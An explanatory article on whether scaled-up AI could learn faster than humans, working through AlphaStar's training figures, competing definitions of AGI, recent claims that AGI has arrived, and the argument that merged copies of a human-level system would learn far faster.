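# Learning speed and AGI: whether scaled-up AI could learn far faster than humans, and whether AGI means that

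## What it means to learn faster than a human

Learning speed is the amount of experience or time a learner needs to do something well. It has become part of the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Current AI systems acquire most of their skill from more text, recordings and practice than anyone could get through in a lifetime. Some people conclude from this that such systems lack general intelligence, however much they can do. Others think the amount of training doesn't matter if the finished system can do the work.

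The dispute mixes up three claims. The first is that general intelligence requires fast learning by definition, so a slow learner with many skills does not qualify (definitions of AGI differ on this). The second is a prediction that a system at human level would soon learn faster than humans, because its owners could copy it, set the copies to different work and merge what they learned. The third is that more computing power can produce a general intelligence, a fast learner, or both.

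A person can accept any of these and reject the rest. For example, someone may hold that AGI means fast learning and that no amount of computing will achieve it. Someone else may think that AGI does not require fast learning, but that copying the AI would lead to it soon afterwards.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, store what it has learned. In training, a program feeds the network an example and computes the loss, a number that grows with the error in the network's output. It then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The minus sign is there because the gradient ∇L points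 towards higher loss. Training takes a great many steps because each small step changes little, and a large step that fits one example well tends to worsen the network's answers to others.

Programs usually average the gradient over a batch of examples before they take a step, so different machines can each work on part of the batch and add up their results. Much of the argument about copies depends on this.

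Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text. A leading model goes through tens of trillions of fragments. By comparison, a LessWrong essay replying to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that a twelve-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words. In reinforcement learning, a later stage for language models and the main one for many game-playing systems, the model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score can carry very little information, since a long game may yield only a single number, for a win or a loss, after thousands of decisions.

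In-context learning does not change a model's weights. A model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after one example in its input, because pretraining has taught it to pick up such patterns. The new knowledge lasts only as long as the text stays in the input, unless another program saves it.

Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it. One set of weights serves every user, so a change made for one customer would affect all of them. Further training on narrow material can also erode existing skills, and a changed model needs new tests. Such models lack what researchers call continual learning, which is lasting learning after release without the loss of earlier skills.

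### Three measures of speed

"Faster" can refer to at least three quantities. Data efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Calendar speed is how much real time it takes to reach that level. Breadth is how many skills it learns at once. A student who passes an exam after reading one textbook over a year has used data more efficiently than a student who reads forty textbooks in a month and gets the same mark, but the second student took eleven months less.

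A rough formula connects data efficiency with calendar speed. If a learner needs an amount of experience D, gathers it at rate r in each of n parallel streams, and can combine the streams without loss, it needs about D / (n × r) of time. A learner with a very large D can therefore still finish first if n is large enough. This depends heavily on combining the streams without loss, and whether that is possible is an open question for most kinds of skill.

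Measured data efficiency also depends on which experience is counted. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while developers train self-driving systems on billions of miles, but the teenager already has some seventeen years of experience seeing and moving about. Byrnes grants that this comparison is unfair. But he argues that no known general learning method could spend eighteen years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in thirty hours, so he thinks a gap remains even after correcting for prior knowledge. A program that practises on an internal model of a game needs fewer real games, but he would also count the imagined games when comparing it with a person, because a person who replays a memory is mostly not taking in anything new.

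### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, shows how much these measures can differ. It plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. Each player picks one of three "races", which have different units and need different strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that played on the game's public servers.

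The networks first learned to imitate humans by predicting the moves in 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22%. At about ten minutes a game, that is roughly 18.5 years of play. Imitation alone produced agents better than 84% of ranked players, and the later stages of training depended on it. In a smaller experiment, the team rated agents on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" bot scores 418. The best agent trained with human data reached 1,540, while reinforcement learning without human data reached 149.

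The next stage was reinforcement learning in a league of twelve learning agents. Each race had one main agent, one "main exploiter" that looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and two "league exploiters" that looked for weaknesses in the whole population. The league was partly meant to reduce forgetting, since an agent that trains only against its current self can lose the ability to beat its older versions. In the smaller experiments, such an agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, and adding training games against past versions raised this to 71%.

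Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised chips, or 384 for the whole league, while many ordinary processors ran the game. Copies of each agent's network played 16,000 matches at the same time and sent the records to a central learner, which updated the weights. The copies fetched the new weights every ten seconds.

Published accounts disagree on how many years of play this amounted to, giving figures of 200, 13,300 and 60,000. The figure of 200 comes from DeepMind's January 2019 blog post *AlphaStar*, which reports up to 200 years per agent over 14 days for an earlier version that played one race on one map. Vinyals and colleagues give no total for the later version, but their technical details allow an estimate. Each learner processed about 50,000 agent steps a second and used all its data twice, which suggests 25,000 new steps a second. A step covered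 about 0.37 seconds of game time on average, so every second of training added about 9,250 seconds of play. Over 44 days, that comes to about 1,100 years for each agent, or 13,400 for all twelve. The same calculation in the reply to Byrnes gives 13,300. If the 50,000 steps were all new, the total would double to about 27,000 years, still well below 60,000.

*Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool in the Study of Complex Skill Learning* reports that StarCraft professionals practice six to nine hours a day, six days a week, and often have a decade or more of experience in games of this type. Ten years at that rate is 19,000 to 28,000 hours, or two to three years of nonstop play. *The structure of performance and training in esports* cites interviews with 115 elite players of various computer games that found an average of 5.28 hours a day, which is about 19,000 hours over ten years if they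 played every day.

AlphaStar was much less data-efficient than a human professional. One agent used roughly 350 to 500 times as much play as a professional, and the whole league used 4,000 to 6,000 times as much. Neither ratio is an exact comparison. The main agents could not have improved as they did without their sparring partners, which favours the larger figure, but professionals also benefit from their opponents' practice. Few players keep professional hours for a full ten years, so the true gap is probably wider.

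Even after all that play, AlphaStar had not clearly overtaken the professionals. It placed above 99.8% of ranked players, with ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for its three races. The team used the same method to rate Dario Wünsch, a professional who worked on the project, at 6,334.

Measured in calendar time, however, the network was about eighty times faster, taking 44 days against ten years, not counting the imitation stage or the years of engineering. It was faster because thousands of copies played at once and trained one set of weights. No single copy played much faster than a person would. Dividing 9,250 seconds of play per second among 16,000 matches gives about 0.6 times normal speed for each match (1.2 times on the generous reading).

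AlphaStar's abilities are much narrower than a human's. Each network played one race of one game. Professionals also tend to specialise in a race, but they can do other things too, such as read patch notes and drive a car. The finished networks also did not learn from their opponents. When the game's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test, the team did not retrain AlphaStar and used only the four maps that remained from the old set. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the test does not directly measure how well it would do against people who played it repeatedly and looked for its weaknesses.

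The AlphaStar results date from 2019 and are a poor guide to what AI systems can do now. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each and beat the human reference score on 15 of 26, according to the reply to Byrnes, but it did very badly on some games that reward long exploration. Large language models have advanced furthest in breadth, since a single network learns law, chemistry and programming in the same training run. AlphaStar is still a useful example because its numbers are public and different measures of its learning speed give clearly different results.

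### From computing to fast learning

People who expect more computing to yield fast learners may have any of three routes in mind, and they often do not say which.

A network with more weights can reach the same error from fewer examples, so making a model larger may make every copy of it more data-efficient, though how much data this saves has to be measured. The reply to Byrnes gives this as part of the reason people learn from so little data. The brain has around 150 trillion connections, many more than the weights in any known network, although nobody knows how many weights one connection is worth.

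AlphaStar pooled the learning of many copies, which reduced the calendar time needed for training but did not improve data efficiency, since it still took 1,100 years of play. StarCraft suits this method unusually well because a game lasts ten minutes, the computer scores it automatically, and anyone with enough processors can run thousands of games at once. If the outcome of a decision takes a year to appear, a thousand copies can observe a thousand outcomes, but only after that year has passed.

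The copies also need to have different experiences. In the smaller experiments, main agents that trained alone scored 1,540, and adding both kinds of exploiter raised this to 1,824, though some of the gain may have come from the extra play. DeepMind kept a separate network for each race, so AlphaStar is no evidence that copies with different jobs can merge their skills into one set of weights, which the prediction about copies requires.

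Automated research is a less direct route. It uses computing power to run AI systems that do AI research, in the hope that they find a better learning method. Human researchers have already found some better methods. Dreamer 4, from 2025, for example, first learns a model of how the game Minecraft behaves and then practises inside that model. It learned to collect diamonds, a long and difficult task, from 2,500 hours of recordings and no live play, and it did better than earlier systems that used a hundred times as much data.

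Researchers disagree about whether such methods also save computing. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system running at human speed will need about one consumer gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. The essay responding to him argues that the known ways to save data mostly require more computing for each real example, and estimates that training an AGI would take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best such card. The examples so far mostly support the essay, but they come from existing methods, and Byrnes's guess is about a method that hasn't been discovered yet.

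## Whether AGI means a system that learns fast

Some definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, and others on how well it learns. This split is older than the term AGI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, defined the field as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. A rival definition, paraphrased from another pioneer, John McCarthy, is that the field aims to make machines do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the Google researcher François Chollet (2019) compares the two definitions and argues that the field mostly followed Minsky's, and so became very good at building programs that perform single tasks without anything like human intelligence.

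Two early definitions of "AGI" do not specify how quickly a system must learn. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Gubrud's "speed" seems to be the speed at which the brain operates, and a system only has to match it. A 2007 book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin added that such systems should learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built.

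### Definitions based on learning

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Suppose two systems start with the same prior knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither could have expected. The more intelligent system is the one that ends up with more skill. In outline, his measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

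Prior knowledge and experience are in the denominator because a developer can use either to raise a system's skill without improving its ability to learn. A programmer can write the answers into the system, or train it on so many examples that few situations are new to it. The difficulty term raises the score when the test situations are unlike anything in the practice material. If two systems with little prior knowledge reach the same skill at the same task, one after 100 hours and the other after 10,000, the second scores about a hundredth as high.

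Chollet's measure separates the learner, called an "intelligent system", from what it produces, a "skill program" that handles one task. During training, the skill program responds to a situation, the task returns a score and feedback, and the intelligent system updates itself and generates a new skill program. During evaluation, the last skill program runs without the intelligent system. In Chollet's example of a game-playing network, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program.

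On that reading, any intelligence AlphaStar had belonged to DeepMind's training set-up, not to the networks that played on the public servers. A large language model is harder to classify because it has fixed weights, like a skill program, but also resembles a learner in that it can learn in context. Chollet's scheme doesn't settle which it is, since he allows a skill program some working memory and some ability to adapt within its task.

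He supports the separation with an argument about chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn something else. A chess program may have reached the same strength by a method that wouldn't help with any other task. Skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. For the same reason, a high score on a test that psychologists designed for people may not mean the same thing when a machine gets it.

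Chollet measures intelligence relative to humans. He wants tests to assume only the knowledge people are born with, which he takes to be about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He offers his definition as one that researchers can use, not as the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word can be reduced to it.

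In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the term AGI and making Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) the goal instead. The group includes Yann LeCun, a leading neural network researcher who has long doubted that language models will reach human-level intelligence. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. The group would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills.

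One reason Goldfeder and colleagues give is that people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet ordinary chess software beats him easily, so they conclude that humans are bad at chess. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied to an earlier version of this argument. He said the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no actual person has enough of these, and that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The two sides disagree mainly about whether "general" should describe what the brain could learn in principle or what it can learn in a lifetime.

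They also argue that learning is easier to measure than ability, because the speed of adapting to a new task is a single quantity, while a list of everything a system should be able to do would never end. Measuring learning is harder than this suggests, because someone has to choose the new tasks, and a system may adapt quickly to some and slowly to others. They also don't say what makes a task useful.

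Chollet's measure and SAI both reward fast learning, but in different senses. Chollet divides by experience, so he measures data efficiency, and he treats time efficiency as a separate matter. Goldfeder and colleagues want to minimise adaptation time, which is closer to calendar speed. AlphaStar would score very poorly on Chollet's measure, since one agent needed more than a thousand years of play, but rather well on SAI, since training took 44 days. A developer with enough computers could therefore improve a system's SAI score without improving its data efficiency, at least for tasks that allow parallel practice.

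Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, in November 2025. Sutskever thinks the term AGI caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could beat the world champion but do nothing else. People wanted a system that could do everything, and pretraining seemed to promise one because more pretraining made models better at nearly everything at once. He says this "overshot the target", since a human being is not an AGI by that standard. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they make up for it by learning throughout their lives.

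Sutskever describes the system he would like to build as a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, an eager student who knows little. Its makers would release it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would spend some time learning each job by trial and error. Patel sums this up as a mind that can learn every job, as opposed to one that already knows how to do them all, and Sutskever agrees. He gives no figure for how fast the system should learn.

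To explain what he thinks is wrong with present models, Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are a more extreme version of the first. The analogy shares the idea behind Chollet's denominator, that a result reached with little practice is better evidence of how someone will handle the next problem.

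### Definitions based on performance

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that can do most "economically valuable work" better than people. The definition sets no condition on how the systems acquire their abilities, so a system trained on ten thousand human lifetimes of data could meet it.

*AGI*, a short briefing by METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, quotes this and several other definitions. Its own definition covers systems that could do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months. Such projects may require some learning, because someone who spends six months on one learns what has already failed, how the other people on it work and why they made earlier decisions. A system with fixed weights might manage by keeping notes and rereading them. Without some such substitute for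 learning, it would probably not meet the definition, even though the definition does not mention learning.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, first published in 2023, separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Its five levels of performance run from "Emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person. METR reports that the framework placed systems like ChatGPT at the lowest level. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the framework matches most earlier uses of the term to its second level, "Competent AGI". The answer to a yes-or-no question about AGI therefore depends partly on which level the person asking means.

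A more detailed proposal comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test this they adapt a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed by analysing more than a century of test results. It gives them ten areas worth 10% each, and a system needs 100% to count as AGI:

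- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

The "speed" in this list is processing speed, which covers tasks such as reading, typing, simple arithmetic and reacting to a signal. A system could get full marks for it without being able to learn anything. Learning is tested under long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it, with tests such as recalling a story later or sticking to a user's correction without a reminder. On-the-spot reasoning also includes a small test of learning, in which the system has to work out an unstated rule from feedback on its answers.

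Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 27% overall and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. Both got 3% of a possible 10% for speed and 0% for memory storage. These totals are out of date for current AI. Under this definition, a model with no lasting memory could score at most 90%, even if it scored perfectly on everything else. The definition is therefore based on performance but still requires learning, though only as much as a well-educated adult can manage.

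### Definitions in between

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some seventy definitions from the literature into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They called the formal version universal intelligence, and it can be written as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning any computable situation that takes in actions and gives out observations and rewards. The sum runs over all such environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. There is no general way to compute K, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score.

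The formula contains no term for learning, but a high score requires it, because no designer can prepare an agent for every computable environment. The agent has to work out which environment it is in and adjust, and it collects more reward if it adjusts sooner. Chollet makes a similar point about the one-sentence version of the definition, which he reads as combining skill with the ability to handle tasks not known in advance. But universal intelligence counts reward earned by learning the same as reward earned from built-in knowledge, which Chollet's denominator is meant to prevent. It also ranks agents without setting a threshold for AGI.

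The framework by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind includes learning as one of ten faculties. The others are perception, generation, attention, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. The framework covers six types of learning, including learning from watching others, from practice and from rewards. For each faculty, a tester would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, then calculate what percentage of the adults the system beats.

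Burnell and colleagues set no single threshold for AGI, but they say a system that lags behind humans in any one of their ten faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. A footnote adds that many current systems learn only in training or from their input, and that a system must retain what it learns to behave robustly. They don't count response speed among the faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also report that good tests of learning are largely missing, so nobody can yet reliably measure how well a system learns.

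### Two imagined systems

Two extreme cases make the differences easier to see. System A does every office job that exists today as well as an expert. Its weights are fixed, it keeps nothing from one assignment to the next, and it can't master a job that appears after its training. System B begins with no more knowledge than a newborn, but it can learn any job a person can learn, with about as much experience and time as a person would need. The table's entries for System B apply before it has learned anything.

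| Definition | System A: skilled but fixed | System B: ignorant but able to learn | Must it learn far faster than a human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Very low score | About human level | No |
| SAI, from Goldfeder and colleagues | No | No, unless it can go on to exceed humans | No stated minimum, but it must end up better than humans |
| Sutskever, speaking to Patel | No | Close to what he describes | No stated minimum |
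| OpenAI's charter | Only if it outperforms people and office work is most of the valuable work | No | No |
| METR | Yes, if it can complete projects lasting months | No | No |
| *Levels of AGI* | A high level, unless learning new skills counts as one of the tasks | No | Not below the "Superhuman" level |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, at most 90% | No, at most 70% | No |
| Legg and Hutter | A score with no pass mark, reduced by failures in unfamiliar environments | A score with no pass mark, reduced by early mistakes | No, but faster learning raises the score |
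| Burnell and colleagues | Below humans in learning | Below humans in memory, among other faculties | No |

System B can score at most 70% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues because it has not yet studied three of the scale's areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. It would do much better after twenty years of education. Even then, a single System B might not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter or METR's definition. These performance-based definitions require a breadth that people have only as a group, since no one person learns most of the jobs in an economy.

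None of these definitions requires a system to learn far faster than people do. Those that require superhuman performance come closest. A "Superhuman" system in *Levels of AGI* would have to beat all skilled humans at learning, if learning is one of the tasks. SAI's standard is the skill a system eventually reaches. Goldfeder and colleagues want adaptation to be as quick as possible, but they don't say how quick is enough. Even the highest profile that Burnell and colleagues describe, at the 99th percentile in every faculty, only means learning about as well as the best learners in an ordinary sample of adults.

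The learning-based definitions require AGI to learn new things about as efficiently as a person, so they don't support the claim that AGI must be a very fast learner by definition. That claim describes something closer to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. Whether such a system would soon follow a human-level one is an empirical question that definitions can't settle.

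### Whether fixed skills are enough

The main argument against counting System A as AGI is that the world changes. When people say that a StarCraft professional can play the game, they assume the player can adjust. If an opponent tries something nobody has seen before, the professional may lose the first few games but will then find an answer. A program with fixed weights might beat the same player in a five-game match but do much worse over a hundred games in a month, because the human would study how it plays and it would not adapt. According to this argument, the program lacks part of what people normally mean by being able to play the game.

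The argument then extends to work in general. Laws change, companies reorganise and negotiators meet people who don't behave like the last ones. Researchers spend most of their time on things nobody has done before. A new situation often provides only a few examples to learn from, so a system that needs thousands will always be behind. If nearly every occupation is like this, then a collection of fixed skills, however large, is not general intelligence.

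AlphaStar partly fits the argument, since DeepMind kept it off the new maps instead of retraining it. The claim that professionals would have learned to beat it is plausible, but it is untested because AlphaStar played anonymously.

The argument combines continual learning and data efficiency, but a system can have one without the other. It could update its weights every night and still need a million examples for each change, or it could learn from three examples and forget what it learned by morning. System A has neither ability, so it doesn't show which of the two matters.

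How efficient a learner has to be also depends on how quickly its field changes. It can keep up if it needs less experience to adjust to a change than the job provides before the next change makes that adjustment useless. An accountant facing new tax rules once a year may have a lot to learn from, because the rules come with official guidance and thousands of firms apply them to real cases. Someone negotiating with a particular opponent may have only one afternoon of conversation. Current models can handle some rule changes by reading the new rules as part of their input. The argument that AGI must learn fast is much stronger for work like the negotiation, where the relevant facts are private, unwritten or appear only once.

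It therefore supports requiring AGI to learn about as efficiently as people do in the jobs they actually hold, but not faster than they do. It also assumes that adjusting to change is part of having a skill. Someone who thinks of AGI purely as a workforce could reject that assumption and replace the system when it goes out of date.

Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues against worrying much about slow training. This bears on the argument about a changing world but does not answer it directly. Patel agrees that current models learn far less efficiently than people, and he mentions data efficiency as one definition of intelligence, but he argues that the inefficiency may not matter commercially. If a person had to read every public code repository on the internet to become a competent programmer, nobody would pay for the training, because that person could then work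 on only one project at a time. A model can work on a huge number of projects at once, so its developer can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions.

Spreading the cost of training over many uses works for skills that many people need and that stay the same for a while. Suppose that teaching a model a skill costs $100 million. Over a billion sessions, that comes to ten cents a session, which is cheap for most professional work. If the skill goes out of date after a month, during which customers use it only ten million times, the cost is $10 a session. If it is useful for only one negotiation, the whole $100 million goes toward that negotiation.

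Patel accepts a limit of this kind. He thinks common tasks are easy to include in training because they are common, and that some jobs were predictable enough for earlier machines to automate. But he says other jobs, including software engineering, involve problems every day that are far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now, largely because AI makes them more useful.

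His reply is a good reason to expect companies to build something like System A and make money from it. Such a system would largely meet a definition like OpenAI's, which is about economically valuable work. But his reply is not a reason to think the system would meet Chollet's definition, since a system can be very profitable and still have acquired its skills inefficiently.

### Claims that AGI is already here

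In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that AI systems had already achieved generality, and that later generations would see them as the first true examples of AGI despite their flaws. They compared these systems with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was very slow and unreliable by modern standards.

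Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a fuller case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. They work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, reports that they define general intelligence by breadth (abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those areas). They argue that it does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, because people count as generally intelligent without either. They also argue that it does not require a human-like mind or superintelligence, because neither is part of the concept.

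They then look at three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation of the kind that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at international olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They conclude that leading language models have passed the first two, and that requiring the third would be unfair.

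Chen and colleagues also reject learning speed as a requirement. They treat speed and efficiency as possible results of general intelligence, not part of its definition, and they object that industry leaders ask for instant learning when nobody expects this of a person. This objection works against anyone who demands instant learning, but less well against the argument from a changing world, under which a system only has to learn from a reasonable amount of experience and retain what it learns. Almost everyone can do that, so requiring it of machines seems fair by Chen and colleagues' own rule of treating machines and people alike.

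They could reply with the example of severe amnesia. Some people can no longer form lasting memories of facts and events, yet they can talk, reason and use what they learned before, and it would be odd to say they lack general intelligence. This is strong evidence that the ability to form lasting memories is not essential to intelligence at a given moment. The example helps less if AGI is defined by the ability to do jobs, since a person with severe amnesia would have great difficulty keeping most jobs. People with amnesia can also often learn new physical skills through practice, so the comparison with System A is not exact.

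Goldfeder and colleagues object that language alone is not enough for intelligence. They point to a test that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a model could be generally intelligent in their sense and still fall far short of OpenAI's or METR's definitions of AGI, which both concern how much of the world's work it can do.

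Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition affects whether current systems count as AGI. He took a simplified claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and assessed it under several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a performance-based definition. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests and learning efficiency, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. He acknowledges that he chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and newer systems might do better. But the results differed because the definitions measure different things, and that would still be true with newer systems.

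The same difficulty came up in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said that, personally, "I do think we're there." OpenAI's charter has included a definition of AGI since 2018. Neither man said which definition he was using, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

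The AGI Society, which is associated with a long-running academic conference on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. These include Turing's conversation test, Wozniak's coffee test and an employment test from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who thought a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The society found that no test is generally accepted and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities these tests require.

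The results it collected are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar game-like environments, though the organisation behind that test warns against treating a top score as proof of AGI. OpenAI had also announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, but a different, unreleased model produced it, so it isn't evidence of what Astra can do.

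On these figures, Astra has a reasonable claim to be AGI by Chen and colleagues' standard of expert performance in several fields. The claim is much weaker under METR's definition. Benchmark scores do not translate directly into shares of work, but a model that fails more than half of a test of automation has not shown that it can automate the vast majority of non-physical jobs. Huang and Brockman might each be right under some definition, but nobody can check without knowing which definition each is using.

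## The argument that copies of a human-level system would learn far faster

The definition of AGI doesn't require it to learn far faster than people, but some people expect a human-level system to do so soon because its owners could copy it. A new accountant has to learn the job from the beginning even though other accountants already know it, whereas a developer can duplicate a trained model, with everything it has learned, in the time it takes to copy a file. If the copies worked in different places and merged what they learned, the combined system could gain many lifetimes of experience in a year.

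Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The system learns as well as a human, so it gains about as much skill from the same experience in the same time.
2. Its owners can copy it, including everything it has learned so far.
3. They have enough computing power to run many copies at once.
4. The copies can gather different experience at the same time.
5. The owners can quickly combine what the copies learn, so that every copy has it.
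6. The system as a whole therefore learns far faster than any human.

Calling a system "human-level" establishes at most the first premise, and only under some definitions. System B, the imagined learner with a newborn's knowledge, satisfies that premise. System A, the skilled system with fixed weights, does not, although it might count as AGI under OpenAI's charter. Ten thousand copies of System A could do a great deal of work, but they would learn nothing from it because their weights are fixed.

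The argument's other premises do not follow from the system being human-level. The system can be copied because it is software, and so can a weak chess program. Running the copies takes chips and money. If Byrnes is right that a human-level system could run on about one consumer graphics card, 10,000 copies would need about 10,000 cards, which a large technology company could easily afford. If each copy needed a thousand cards, the 10,000 copies would need ten million.

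Giving each copy different experience is also harder than it sounds. Ten thousand copies need ten thousand places to learn, with employers who will tolerate their mistakes, and each copy must be able to tell whether its work went well. In a comment included in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks current systems are worse than people at checking their own work reliably and learn less from each attempt. He considers both to be differences of degree and says AI is improving at both.

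The most demanding premise is that copies can combine what they learn. People can't merge their memories, so a machine could match a person in every respect and still be unable to merge what its copies learn. Owners may also have reasons not to merge it. A law firm would not want what one copy learned about its client to reach another copy working for the other side.

### Where the argument comes from

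In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two of the ideas behind this argument, speed superintelligence and collective superintelligence. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines the first as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The second consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*.

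*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, lists the advantages Bostrom expects digital minds to have. Their components would be ten million times faster than neurons and could communicate about two million times faster. Their owners could copy them without limit, the copies could have well-aligned goals, and some forms of AI could share memories.

The figure of ten million compares components, not whole minds. AlphaStar also ran on electronic chips, and each copy played at about human speed. If a mind thought a thousand times faster than a person, it could finish a hundred-hour textbook in six minutes, but it would still have to wait as long as any doctor to see whether a patient recovered. Adding members to a group helps only where they can divide the work. In an example from the reading group's notes, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet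 ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner.

Merging what copies learn is central to the case Geoffrey Hinton has made since 2023, though the members of a collective superintelligence do not have to merge anything. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. His *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* contrasts digital computers with brains and with low-power analog machines that would imitate them. A brain's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its hardware, so the knowledge dies with the brain. A younger learner can acquire some of it by imitating the older one's outputs, but Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process". A digital model can run on many machines, so thousands of copies can study different data and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights.

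Hinton explained the steps in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Each copy works out how its own data would change the weights, and then every copy applies the average of those changes. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he compared the result to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them has learned.

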